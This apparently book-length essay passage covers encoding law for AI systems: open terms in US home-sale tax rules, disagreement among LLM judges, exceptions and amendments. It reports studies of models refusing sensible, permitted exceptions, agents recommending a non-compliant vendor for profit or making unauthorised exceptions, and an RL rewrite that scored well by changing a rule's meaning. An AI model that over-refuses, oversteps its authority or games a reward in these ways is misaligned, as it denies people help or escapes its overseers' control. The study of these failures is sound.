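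When an owner has more than one home, which one is the "principal residence" depends on all the facts and circumstances (eCFR). Ordinarily it is the home the owner uses for most of the year. Some commentators wanted a test that looked at each day instead of each year, but Treasury rejected the idea (Federal Register, 2002).

The meaning of "principal residence" can determine whether a seller can exclude a gain from her income. Suppose a woman owns a city flat and a lake house for five years. She spends seven months of each year in the flat and five at the lake, then sells the lake house at a gain of $200,000. If her principal residence is determined year by year, it is ordinarily the flat throughout, so she can exclude none of the gain. If each home counts as her principal residence on the days she lives there, the lake house has 25 months of qualifying use, one more than the statute requires,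 and she can exclude the whole gain.

Treasury added that the majority test does not settle the question on its own. The Journal of Accountancy notes that other factors include where the owner works and where family members live, and the list is not exhaustive. If the woman works near the lake and her children live there all year, those factors favour the lake house, while the majority test favours the flat. The regulation gives no weights for combining them.

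### Where the open question goes

All the methods need an answer about the lake house:

| Method | Who answers | When | What others can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labeled examples | The person or model that writes the labels | Before training | The label, if the developer keeps the dataset |
| In-context policy | The model | At each use | The model's stated reasons |
| Catala or OpenFisca | Whoever enters the facts | For each case | An input to the program |
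| Deontic checker | Whoever states the facts | For each case | A fact in the proof |

In a labeled dataset, it is easy to miss how a labeler interpreted an open term. A labeler who treats the flat as the principal residence marks the exclusion as prohibited and, with only two labels available, cannot record any doubt. Training then teaches the model to favor the same reading for other owners with two homes, although nobody has adopted it as a rule.

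A program cannot contain an undefined term, but a formal encoding can still leave the term to be interpreted by whoever enters the facts. Merigoux and colleagues present Catala as a tool for areas of law, including tax law, that generally need no human judgment. Yet their encoding of section 121 takes as an input a list of the periods in which the seller used the property as a principal residence. For the lake house, someone must enter either five periods of five months or none. The program excludes $200,000 in the first case and nothing in the second, and its log does not mark either result as uncertain.

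Encoding the regulation as defeasible rules instead would require ranking combinations of factors, and Treasury has ranked none. One rule would make the home used most of the year the principal residence, and stronger rules would override it when other factors favoured another home. Even if each of the six further factors in the regulation simply favoured one home or the other, there would be 64 combinations to rank. Facts outside the list can matter too, so even a ranking of all 64 would not cover every case.

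Formal methods therefore don't settle what an open term means, but they record the chosen answer as a separate entry. This is useful because a tax official can find, dispute and change that entry before running the program again, whereas a trained model has no such entry to correct.

The benefit disappears if nobody notices that the question is open. Because OpenFisca defaults to false and a deontic prover discards an exception whose facts are missing, a question nobody has considered looks the same as one somebody has answered "no". Encoders can reduce this risk by recording who answered each open question and on what grounds.

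### Measuring disagreement

He and colleagues measured how often models disagree about whether an answer complies with a rule. They call the underlying problem interpretive ambiguity, a label that covers open texture and vagueness as well as ambiguity in the narrow sense. Their measure starts from a set of reasonable interpreters, whose readings rely on the text, have some legal or practical support and do not contradict themselves. For a scenario s, the disagreement is the Shannon entropy of their judgments:

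D(s) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach judgment y. Suppose five judges consider whether a chatbot's answer complies with a rule. Three say yes and two say no, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4:

D = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97 bits

With five judges and two possible answers, a unanimous panel gives zero bits, a 4–1 split gives 0.72, and a 3–2 split gives the maximum of 0.97.

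He and colleagues adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude as rules, and took 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, as scenarios. Five open models served as judges: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. The judges first applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations, then applied the five rules with the most disagreement to all 5,000.

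For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the scenarios. The panel split most often, in 94% of scenarios, on a rule that the answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment. It split in 86% of scenarios on a rule that the answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit." The average entropies for these two rules, 0.81 and 0.75, imply that about half of all scenarios for each rule produced a 3–2 split.

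These numbers probably overstate how open the rules are. Many ordinary conversations have nothing to do with equality. A pancake recipe, for example, doesn't "clearly recognize" any right, but it doesn't offend against equality either. The judges could answer only yes or no, so some of their disagreement is probably about how to answer when a rule is irrelevant.

He and colleagues reworded Anthropic's principles for comparing two answers as requirements that each answer must meet by itself. This made the problem of open terms worse, because two judges can agree on which of two answers is more respectful of equality without agreeing on how much respect is enough.

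The judges also had to answer without explanation, so nobody can check whether their reasoning was coherent and grounded in the rule, as the definition of a reasonable interpreter requires.

### Telling the judges how to read

Courts limit disagreement partly by sharing methods of interpretation, so He and colleagues based their instructions to the judges on such methods. The "narrow" instruction, modelled on textualism, was to follow the plain words and ignore any wider aim. The "broad" instruction, modelled on purposivism, was to serve the aim even if that meant departing from the words. The other ten came from canons in *Reading Law*, a treatise by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. All five judges received the same instruction, and the table shows the average entropy for the five most disputed rules.

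| What the answer must do | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Most instructions reduced disagreement, but none worked best for every rule. The canon that every word should add something to the meaning had the lowest average disagreement across the five, 0.52 compared with 0.67 for no instruction. Some of the improvement may have come from a warning that rules can be ambiguous, which appeared only in the prompts with instructions.

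Without an instruction on how to interpret the rules, all five models leaned toward broad readings overall, though they often read the rule on avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. Leaving the method of interpretation unspecified therefore isn't neutral, and a developer who changes the model that labels the data may also change the method without knowing it.

Restricting the set of interpretations can increase entropy, although He et al. argue that it can't because fewer options remain. If ten interpretations give "yes" and two give "no", the entropy is 0.65 bits. If a developer then allows only one interpretation from each side, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Restricting the set helps only if the remaining interpretations tend to agree, which someone has to test for each rule.

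### Rewriting the rule

An agency can also clarify the text itself. To imitate this, He and colleagues had a small model rewrite five rules so that different interpretations would lead to the same judgment. A larger Qwen model judged each draft under all twelve instructions. In the RL version, the reward for a draft was

r = 0.8 × (1 − average D) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance),

where edit distance measures how many characters changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 5,000 test conversations, disagreement almost vanished. For the selected rewrites, entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03 for a rule on torture and slavery, and from 0.34 to 0.02 for one on long-term risks to humanity. The same Qwen model did the final judging, so the scores show that one model's answers had become less sensitive to instructions, and not that different models agreed.

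The reward does not measure whether the new rule means the same as the old one. The original rule on torture required every answer to "discourage and oppose" it. The selected rewrite requires only that an answer not "promote or condone" it. A pancake recipe arguably fails the first and clearly passes the second, which helps explain why the disagreement went away. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a duty had become a prohibition. (The discussion of this example in the paper swaps the two versions.)

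A method that used prompts instead of RL turned the rule on minimising long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Six of the seven reviewers thought the meaning had changed significantly, and the other was unsure. It is easy to agree on whether an answer contains a song, so selecting rules for consistency can favour a rewrite that changes the meaning. A developer who selects rules this way needs someone to check each rewrite against the original, as He and colleagues recommend.

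### Whether agreement shows a correct reading

The choice of interpreters affects which rules look open. The equality rule caused the most disagreement among the five models, but when He and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B twelve different instructions, its judgments varied less on that rule than on any other. The torture rule split the five models in only 24% of scenarios, but it was the third most disputed rule across the twelve instructions. Each model may apply its own reading of the equality rule consistently while disagreeing with the others.

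Models can also give the same wrong answer, as Kimi and GLM did about unfair contract terms. Models share much of their training data, and two versions from one developer are likely to share more. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that the judges' interpretation of a rule is correct, though high entropy is still a useful sign that the rule needs attention.

Models' judgments can be compared with people's, at least where the legal question is how ordinary readers understand a word. American courts often ask this question. Federal judge Kevin Newsom put it to chatbots in a dispute over whether insurance for "landscaping" covered installing a trampoline. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this use of chatbots on 138 insurance scenarios, each already judged by about 30 people. They asked 15 models about each scenario in nine wordings. Some wordings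 reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked whether the customer was *not* covered.

Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment in all nine wordings, and coin tosses would produce about eight. But the models were not answering at random. Some had a strong bias toward one word, and a model that always answers "yes" gives contradictory judgments when "not" is added to the question. Some wordings were also hard for people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the judgments were consistent in only a third of cases.

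GPT-4 did much better than the smaller models and gave the same judgment in at least eight wordings for 68 of the 138 scenarios. With the simplest wording, its probabilities could predict the human majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

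All these models are old, and the experiment used the first word of each answer, which left no room for reasoning. Current models would probably be more consistent. The results still matter for anyone who labels legal data with a model, because a label could depend on whether the prompt uses the word "permitted" or "prohibited". Asking both ways takes little extra work, and cases with conflicting answers could go to a lawyer for review.

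### Keeping disagreement in the target

A developer doesn't have to settle every disputed case before training. A soft label gives each answer a probability instead of picking one. For the 3–2 split, it would be 0.6 for "complies" and 0.4 for "does not comply". If p is the probability that the model gives to "complies", the SFT loss is

−[0.6 log p + 0.4 log (1 − p)],

which is lowest when p = 0.6. If the developer uses only the majority's answer, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so a 3–2 split and a unanimous panel give the same target. Including the example five times, with three labels of one kind and two of the other, has the same effect as the soft label.

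An ordinary RL reward for the verdict would undo this. If the scorer picks one of the five votes at random and rewards a match, "complies" earns 0.6 on average and "does not comply" earns 0.4. The model earns the most by always answering "complies". To preserve the disagreement, the developer could have the model state a probability q and reward it with

r = 1 − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the chosen vote was "complies" and 0 if it was not. The average reward is then highest at q = 0.6.

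For a term that depends on ordinary meaning, the share of people who think it applies is useful evidence, so 0.17 would be a sensible soft label for coverage of the spilled paint. This method is less suitable for most legal terms. Some dissenting annotators may have missed a paragraph, and a soft label doesn't separate their mistakes from real doubt about the law. It also gives an annotator's reading the same weight as the IRS's. The owner of the lake house still has to put one figure on her tax return, so a probability is useful to her mainly as a sign that she should get advice.

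### Reasoning from decided cases

Past decisions can supply a reason for treating one case like another, which a probability leaves out. Kolt and colleagues describe work that collects earlier decisions to guide what an AI system does in new situations, much as courts use precedent. Jin and colleagues got better results from example cases than from a long safety code, which is encouraging.

Suppose a couple sell their flat because their adult son has lost his job and moved back in. A model trained only on labels would output a verdict. A model trained on a case-based target would compare the sale with decided ones. The closest is the sale prompted by a second child, because in both cases the home became too small for the household. The lottery winner in Treasury's example also moved to a bigger house, but only because the owner could afford it. The answer should also mention differences,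 such as the chance that the son may soon move out again. A tax lawyer who disagrees can then challenge a particular comparison.

Which similarities matter still depends on the purpose of the rule, as Fuller argued about the truck, so the model needs that purpose as well as the authority of each decision. Treasury's examples are part of a regulation, while the ruling on the second child is a letter to one couple. A target that cites both as equal precedents would teach the model to overstate the strength of the son's case.

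## Exceptions, written and unwritten

A case can match every word of a rule and still fall outside it because an exception applies. Some exceptions are written in the text. Section 121(b)(3) bars people who sold another home in the past two years from excluding their gain, but subsection (c) lets some of them exclude part of it. Other exceptions are unwritten. If a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, most people would still let a customer return one that arrived torn.

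Subsection (c) is a stated exception. The torn shirt is an implied one, which follows from a rule's purpose or from another law. *From Literal to Liberal* (2025), which tries to make models more flexible through prompts, describes a company that requires staff to send all urgent announcements through its official email server. The server is down when they need to warn everyone about a security flaw, so following the rule would block the kind of message it was meant to deliver. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how agents misuse what they remember, an implied exception comes from another law. The agent remembers that cheap gifts have no warranty and rejects every repair request for a gift, although regulations require gifts to have the same warranty as other products.

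A waiver is a decision not to apply a rule, made by someone with the power to make it. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) lists age-based exemptions, medical exemptions and discretionary waivers among the ways around British nationality law's requirements for citizenship. An applicant who meets the conditions of an exemption is entitled to it, but a waiver requires an official's approval. A program that treats both as facts about the applicant will pass people whom no official has approved, so its input for a waiver should be the official's decision.

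### Why examples miss combinations

Examples cover stated exceptions badly because exceptions combine. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and most of them are rare. If two exceptions each arise in 1% of cases, they coincide in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or about once in 10,000 examples. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains no such case is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

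Ten exceptions of this kind form 45 pairs, so about 17 would be missing from the sample. Nearly all of the 120 possible groups of three would also be missing.

Real exceptions aren't fully independent. People who sold a home recently may be more likely than other sellers to be moving for work, which would make the job mover's case more common than calculated. Other combinations will be rarer than calculated.

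Suppose 1% of the sellers in a training set are barred by (b)(3), and 1% of sellers, barred or not, are moving for a new job. Among 10,000 sellers, about 100 are barred, of whom about 99 get no exclusion and one gets the reduced exclusion under (c). A model that ignores (c) for barred sellers is right about 99 of the 100. A random test set of 1,000 sellers would probably not reveal the mistake, since it has a 90% chance of containing no barred seller who is moving for a new job.

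Developers can write the rare cases deliberately, as Liu and colleagues did, and a language model could draft all 1,024 combinations quickly. But to label each case correctly, someone has to know which exception prevails in every combination, and anyone who knows that can also write it down as a priority order.

### What a priority order covers

For a single seller, three lines are enough to rank (a), (b)(3) and (c):

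1. If the seller meets the two-year tests and (b)(3) does not bar the sale, the cap is $250,000.
2. Otherwise, if the seller has a reason listed in (c), the cap is a fraction of $250,000.
3. Otherwise, there is no exclusion.

These lines settle all eight combinations of the three conditions:

| Meets the two-year tests | Barred by (b)(3) | Reason listed in (c) | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | $250,000 |
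| Yes | No | Yes | $250,000 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No exclusion |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reduced |
| No | No | No | No exclusion |
| No | No | Yes | Reduced |
| No | Yes | No | No exclusion |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reduced |

Subsection (c) is an exception to an exception, but it doesn't affect a seller who already qualifies for the full cap. A model that had learned from examples to associate a new job with a reduced cap could also wrongly apply the reduced cap to that seller.

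Simpson and colleagues turn longer chains into a single formula. If A is required unless B applies, C cancels B, and D overrides everything, a person passes when

(B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D ∨ A

is true. This settles all 16 combinations, including any that have never occurred. Catala's defaults and the superiority relation in a deontic checker do the same job in other notations.

However, a priority order covers only the conditions it names. The three lines above omit (b)(4), so they could produce the wrong cap for a recently widowed seller.

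### Chains of exceptions in a prompt

Supplying the text to a model avoids the problem of missing examples, but Liu and colleagues found that success still falls as conditions become more deeply nested. Simpson and colleagues tested newer models on an invented law that requires spacecraft crew members to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission.

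In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 cases correctly. In all seven errors, it rejected someone who qualified, such as a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. When the researchers ran those seven cases ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. A prompt designed to make the model consider exemptions separately cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

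GPT-5.4 got every spacecraft case right. By April, Opus 4.6 was missing only one, under the same model name as before. Stronger models have come out since, so this weakness has probably shrunk further. Simpson and colleagues also report a perfect score for their company Aethis's rule engine, but that shows only that the engine applied the rules it was given. These errors still deserve attention because they wrongly reject the people the exceptions were written for.

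### Exceptions that people make without being told

A priority order doesn't help with the torn shirt, because the policy has no exception to rank. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (first posted March 2025, revised April 2026), DiSorbo, Ju and Aral compared how people and models handle such cases. They gave ten scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models, including o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each scenario has a policy and a request to depart from it, which comes in six levels. The shirt, for example, might arrive torn, fraying or merely rumpled. Each person answered all ten, at a random level for each.

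For the torn shirt, 72.7% of people would accept the return, mostly because the damage was not the customer's fault. The models mostly refused. The explanation from OpenAI's o1 was that the shirt was not in its original condition and so did not meet the policy. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, than Claude models in 58, than Llama models in 55 and than Gemini models in 48.

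People also considered how far a request exceeded the policy. When a pizza shop delivered only within ten miles, 90.6% of people refused to deliver to a customer 15 miles beyond the limit, but 59.6% agreed to deliver to one 0.01 miles beyond it. Most models refused almost regardless of the distance.

Prompts helped little. Specifying an ethical theory changed the reasons given but rarely the answer. For example, when the researchers told GPT-4o to reason as a consequentialist, it still declined to pay $10.01 for flour for a friend who had set a $10 limit, on the grounds that the friend might be upset.

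### Training on people's answers

DiSorbo and colleagues then used the human answers as SFT targets, usually training a separate model for each scenario. Some targets were only "yes" or "no", while others added the person's explanation, for an average of about 18 words. To measure the results, they compared refusal rates:

distance = average of |model's refusal rate − people's refusal rate|,

taken over the combinations of scenario and level. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step had reduced this distance only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning did much more:

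| Model | Training targets for each scenario | Scenarios compared | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | Ten | 42.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 303 yes-or-no labels | Four | 29.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 50 answers with explanations | Five | 15.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | Ten | 37.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 303 yes-or-no labels | Ten | 16.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 303 answers with explanations | Ten | 21.9 points |

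In the only comparison that uses the same scenarios and number of examples, labels alone worked slightly better for Gemini than labels with explanations. The Gemini results therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations are critical. One possible reason for the difference is that adding an explanation makes the decision a smaller part of the training target.

The GPT-4o comparisons are less clean because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets. The explanations cover the flour scenario and the labels do not, but this can't account for the difference. Even if the flour-trained model had matched people perfectly, the average distance on the other four scenarios would be 15.9 × 5/4 ≈ 19.9 points, still well below the 29.3 for labels. Explanations therefore helped GPT-4o, with a sixth as many examples as labels.

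These distances mostly measure how well a model reproduces its training data, because the same people's answers were used to train each model and to judge it. A better test is whether training on one scenario helps with the other nine. Models trained on explanations improved on new scenarios, with a distance of 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. Oddly, Gemini did better on new scenarios than on those it had trained on. If the researchers averaged the ten models' refusal rates before comparing them with people's, errors in opposite directions would have cancelled out, which could explain this result.

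The models had learned to respond to how serious each departure was, not just to say yes more often. DiSorbo and colleagues tested this by putting the six levels in every possible order and recalculating the distance each time. The models matched people best when the levels were in the right order.

A model can score well on this measure while making unfair decisions. People refused the torn shirt 27.3% of the time, so a model that turns away 27.3% of customers at random matches that rate exactly, while a model that accepts every torn shirt is 27.3 points off. A shop that reproduces the public's disagreement this way treats identical customers differently. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero made the fine-tuned models far more consistent and would be the better choice for a shop.

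### Tests on newer models

All 13 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Later tests use different questions, so they don't show directly whether newer models would take the shirt back.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 configurations of models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were asked to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed without authority, or valid rules with a justified exception in the user's case. They declined to help in 75.4% of these cases, and helped in only 22.7% of the cases with a justified exception. In more than half of the refusals, the model had discussed the reasons against the rule.

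Here the model advises a person bound by the rule, whereas a customer-service agent administers it, although the rigidity looks the same. Pattison and colleagues also count a response as a refusal if it offers sympathy or directs the user to an appeal without explaining how to break the rule, though that may be the best answer when the rule is valid. Greater willingness to help was not enough either, because Grok 4, which helped most often (in 58% of these cases), also helped in a third of the cases where the rule was fair and the user had no good reason to break it.

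*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 132 customer-service cases with written policies. Eighteen of the models made decisions that matched the policy in 91% to 98% of conversations. The decisions changed little when customers were frustrated or persistent. Current models can therefore apply a written policy reliably, but the benchmark gives no credit for making a sensible exception that isn't in the policy.

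*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) goes further and counts an unauthorised exception made in response to an emotional appeal as a violation. An agent that changed an airline ticket so that a customer could visit his dying father might do well in the study by DiSorbo and colleagues but fail by this standard. The two standards conflict only if nobody has decided what the agent is authorised to do.

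Models can also make unwanted exceptions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines agents that recommend a vendor that lacks a required certification. Its categories include agents that ignore the rule and agents that mention it but recommend the vendor anyway, for instance because the company would still profit after paying the fine. Rigid models and rule-breaking models need different training, so a developer should test for both faults.

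Models that score training answers may also introduce unwanted exceptions. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) had models judge the same conduct against a rule shown alone and within a full set, such as OpenAI's model spec. The judges were more lenient when they saw the full set. Some leniency makes sense because one rule can limit another, as when a request for detail overrides "be concise". But the judges also became more lenient about preventing imminent real-world harm, which is among the spec's highest-ranking rules. If such a judge supplies an RL reward, the model being trained can learn exceptions that nobody wrote or approved.

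### Whose decision it is

The human answers are a doubtful standard in some scenarios. In one, a welfare counsellor can provide food stamps today only to families with a gross monthly income of $150 or less. Other families may wait up to 45 days. For a family with $151, 79.1% of people would provide the benefits immediately. The extra dollar would only delay the family's help, which makes strict refusal seem especially harsh. But the counsellor may have no power to ignore the limit, and the scenario doesn't mention any such power.

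The study treats all these departures as exceptions, although they rest on different grounds:

| Situation | People who would make the exception | Possible basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flour costs one cent more than a friend's limit | 92.3% | The friend's purpose, and likely consent |
| Someone has fainted beyond a red light | 83.3% | The purpose of traffic law, or a defence of necessity |
| Family's income is $1 over the limit | 79.1% | A waiver, if the law allows one |
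| Shirt arrived torn | 72.7% | The purpose of the policy, or consumer law |
| Customer lives 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% | A waiver by the shop |

The popularity of an exception doesn't show whether the person making it has the authority to do so. More people would pay the family early than would deliver the pizza. But the shop's manager can extend the delivery area at will, while a welfare counsellor who pays early may be breaking the law. A model trained on all these answers could learn that small departures from a rule are acceptable without learning who may allow them.

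The choice of people also matters. DiSorbo and colleagues recruited members of the public and note that professionals may keep closer to policy. Evidence from judges suggests the opposite. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The versions differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. Law students behaved similarly, whereas sympathy had some influence on the judges. A model described as "aligned with human judgment" could therefore be aligned with judges, students or the public, who would not all decide alike.

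### For and against rigid rules

Equal treatment is a strong reason to keep to a rule. If a counsellor pays the family that is just over the limit with $151, a family with $152 can ask for the same, and the real limit becomes a higher, unpublished figure. Families who read the official limit and don't apply get nothing, while those who apply anyway and argue may be paid. A model makes this worse because it can handle every application in a state, so an exception it makes routinely has the same effect as a change in the law, without a vote or public notice.

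Rigid rules are also predictable. A seller can calculate the tax on a home before selling it, which would be impossible if the tax depended on how sympathetic the seller seemed. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a lecture in which Posner described another experiment, where AI models and human judges decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without error, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes.

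Posner nevertheless suggests that this consistency may be a weakness, and asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. The main argument for discretion is that rule-makers can't foresee every case. DiSorbo and colleagues draw on the economics of incomplete contracts, which holds that agreements leave gaps because foreseeing and negotiating every possibility costs too much, and sometimes because one side prefers silence. An athlete, for example, may avoid asking for an injury clause because the request could reveal an existing injury. Following the words in an unforeseen case can cause harm that no one chose. But a gap that one side left deliberately is a weaker reason for an exception, because filling it may give that side something it chose not to bargain for.

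The harm caused by refusing should also count. A family that waits 45 days for food suffers far more than the extra dollar could justify. But their hardship is a better reason to give someone the power to waive the limit than to let every counsellor or model ignore it. A named official can give reasons, apply the same approach to the next family and be held accountable for the result. For the torn shirt, the shop can state the implied exception by adding "unless it arrived damaged" to its policy.

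### Teaching a model to refer a case

When a model has no authority to grant a waiver, the training target should usually be neither "yes" nor "no". For the family with $151, a good answer would explain the limit, start the ordinary application and send the case to anyone who can speed it up. The scenarios in the exception study allow only yes or no, so they can't measure whether a model would give such an answer.

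*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) adds the missing option of escalating to a higher authority. Its 2,400 cases come from reports on accidents and emergencies, and in each one a model must cooperate, refuse or escalate. Eight older models averaged 59% accuracy when answering alone and escalated only 3.8% of the cases that did not need it. The researchers then had three agents look separately for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight before a fourth decided. Accuracy fell to 55%, and needless escalation rose to 28%. All three agents were looking for reasons not to cooperate, so the result doesn't count against using several agents in general, but it suggests that adding checks can overwhelm a manager with cases.

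Newer models have trouble with referrals too. In 34 *PersonaChatBench* cases, the assistant has to refuse a request, take a callback number and notify a manager. When the customer said "never mind" after the refusal, the share of cases completed correctly fell from 71.6% to 47.7%. Deng and colleagues count this as a failure to complete the task, but it is also unfair, because only customers who persist get a chance at a waiver. The assistant also made unnecessary referrals when customers asked for the reason behind a decision. On requests it should have approved itself, it handed 31.2% of these customers to a manager, compared with 3.8% of neutral customers.

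Records of past waivers make risky training data unless they show who granted each one and why. In one example in *MemEvoBench*, an agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who had signed for their parcels. A record that includes the reason, such as "the courier confirmed the loss", gives the model a condition to check. If the record also names the manager who approved the refund, the model can be trained to ask that manager instead of repeating the refund.

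## Changing the rule after training

If managers keep granting refunds after day 30, the company may decide to extend the limit to 45 days. It then has to choose a start date and decide whether the new limit also covers a coat bought the week before that date. Amendments to statutes raise the same question. The new version usually governs events from a certain date, while the old version still governs earlier ones. Courts may keep applying the old version for years because they often decide disputes long after the events.

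### Two versions of one rule

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, give an example from German tenancy law. A tenant who receives a notice to leave can object on grounds of hardship. Before 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code required a written objection with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, an email that names the sender has been enough. Suppose two tenants each object by email:

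| Date of the email | Form required on that date | Valid objection? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Written, with a signature | No |
| 20 February 2025 | Legible text that names the sender | Yes |

A judge who hears both cases in 2026 has to apply both versions.

The date that determines which version of a rule applies depends on the rule. In another example, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020, and the client later loses €1.2 million. The law at the time of the audit capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, so the client can't recover the whole loss, although the current cap of €1.5 million would cover it. For the 2017 change to the divorce instrument provision in section 121(d)(3), the dates of the instrument and any later modification matter, and the date of the home sale doesn't determine which version applies.

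An amendment can also affect provisions it doesn't mention. For example, doubling the caps in section 121(b) would double the reduced cap under (c) for someone who moves for a job.

Amending acts often contain only instructions, such as to replace one amount with another. Someone has to merge these into the statute before encoding it or training on it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models produced the exact correct text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Exact matching is a strict test, but even a small error in a date or an amount could change the law in the training data.

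### Repairing a formal encoding

Suppose Congress doubles the caps for sales from 1 January 2027. In OpenFisca, a programmer adds a dated value to each cap. The entry for the general cap would look like this:

```
general:
  values:
    1997-05-07:
      value: 250000
    2027-01-01:
      value: 500000
```

The formula looks up the value for the date of the sale, so it needs no change. A sale in December 2026 still gets the old cap, and one in January 2027 gets the new one. The job mover's cap also changes automatically, as long as the code for (c) refers to this entry instead of repeating the number. OpenFisca lets the programmer attach a legal reference to each value.

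If Congress changes the structure of a rule, the programmer adds a second formula with its start date in the name. According to OpenFisca's *Legislation evolutions*, the program returns the variable's default value for dates before the first formula starts. If someone dated the first formula for section 121 from 2017, the program would wrongly return an exclusion of zero for a person who sold a home in 2010, without any warning.

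Tests should therefore cover old cases as well as new ones. In a test in OpenFisca's *Periods and instants*, the expected income tax on the same monthly salary is 388.89 in January 2014 and 416.67 a year later, after the rate changed. OpenFisca's reforms can also help legislators before they vote. Interoperable Europe describes LexImpact, a project with the French National Assembly that aims to let deputies simulate changes to taxes and benefits.

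In Catala, the programmer edits the code below (b)(1) and reruns the tests. The couples' cap is a separate exception under (b)(2)(A) and is easy to forget. If the programmer makes only the general cap depend on the date, couples who sell in 2027 keep their old cap, and the program reports no error. A test with a married couple and a gain of $600,000 would reveal the mistake.

Adding a higher-priority rule to a rule base may not be enough to replace an old deadline. Suppose the EU extended the 72-hour deadline in Article 33(1) of the GDPR to 96 hours for breaches discovered from a certain date. An encoder could add a duty to notify within 96 hours and rank it above r3, the rule with the 72-hour deadline. The prover would still derive both duties, because a ranking matters only when rules conflict, and a notice within 72 hours satisfies both. The encoder also has to limit r3 to breaches discovered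 before that date and edit r4, which requires reasons for a late notice. Otherwise, a clinic that notified at hour 90 would have to explain a delay that the new law allows. LegalRuleML helps because it can record separately when a rule is in force, when it has effect and which period it applies to.

### Repairing a trained model

A trained model has no separate entry for the cap, so the developer has to find and correct the examples that depend on it. Searching for "$250,000" would miss an example about the job mover that mentions only the reduced cap of $187,500. Records of where each example came from would help. Hu and colleagues wrote each of their cases from a known path through the law, so they could find the cases for an amended paragraph. They would still miss cases written from other paths if the verdicts in those cases depend on that paragraph.

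The old examples remain correct for sales made before the cap changed, so the developer should keep them. The developer should add the date of sale to each one, write new examples for later sales, and retrain on both. A model trained on undated examples learns that one cap applies to every sale.

Knowledge editing is meant to change a model's answers on one subject without retraining the model or affecting its other answers. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of telling a model that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister. The edit should change the model's answer about who is married to the prime minister, but not its answer about when Sunak was born. Some methods adjust the weights that seem to store the fact.

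*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) addresses edits that don't take hold and edits that spill over into related knowledge. An amendment is hard for such methods because an edit to the cap has to change the answers for the single seller and the job mover in 2027 but not in 2026. Provisions are also longer than the facts in typical tests, and *AnyEdit* (2025) reports that existing methods get worse as the text to be updated gets longer.

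*AUTOLAW* (2025) applies editing to legal compliance. Each of its edits pairs a scenario with the expected answer, so the developer would still have to work out what the amendment means for each scenario, as with relabeling.

### Putting the new text in the prompt

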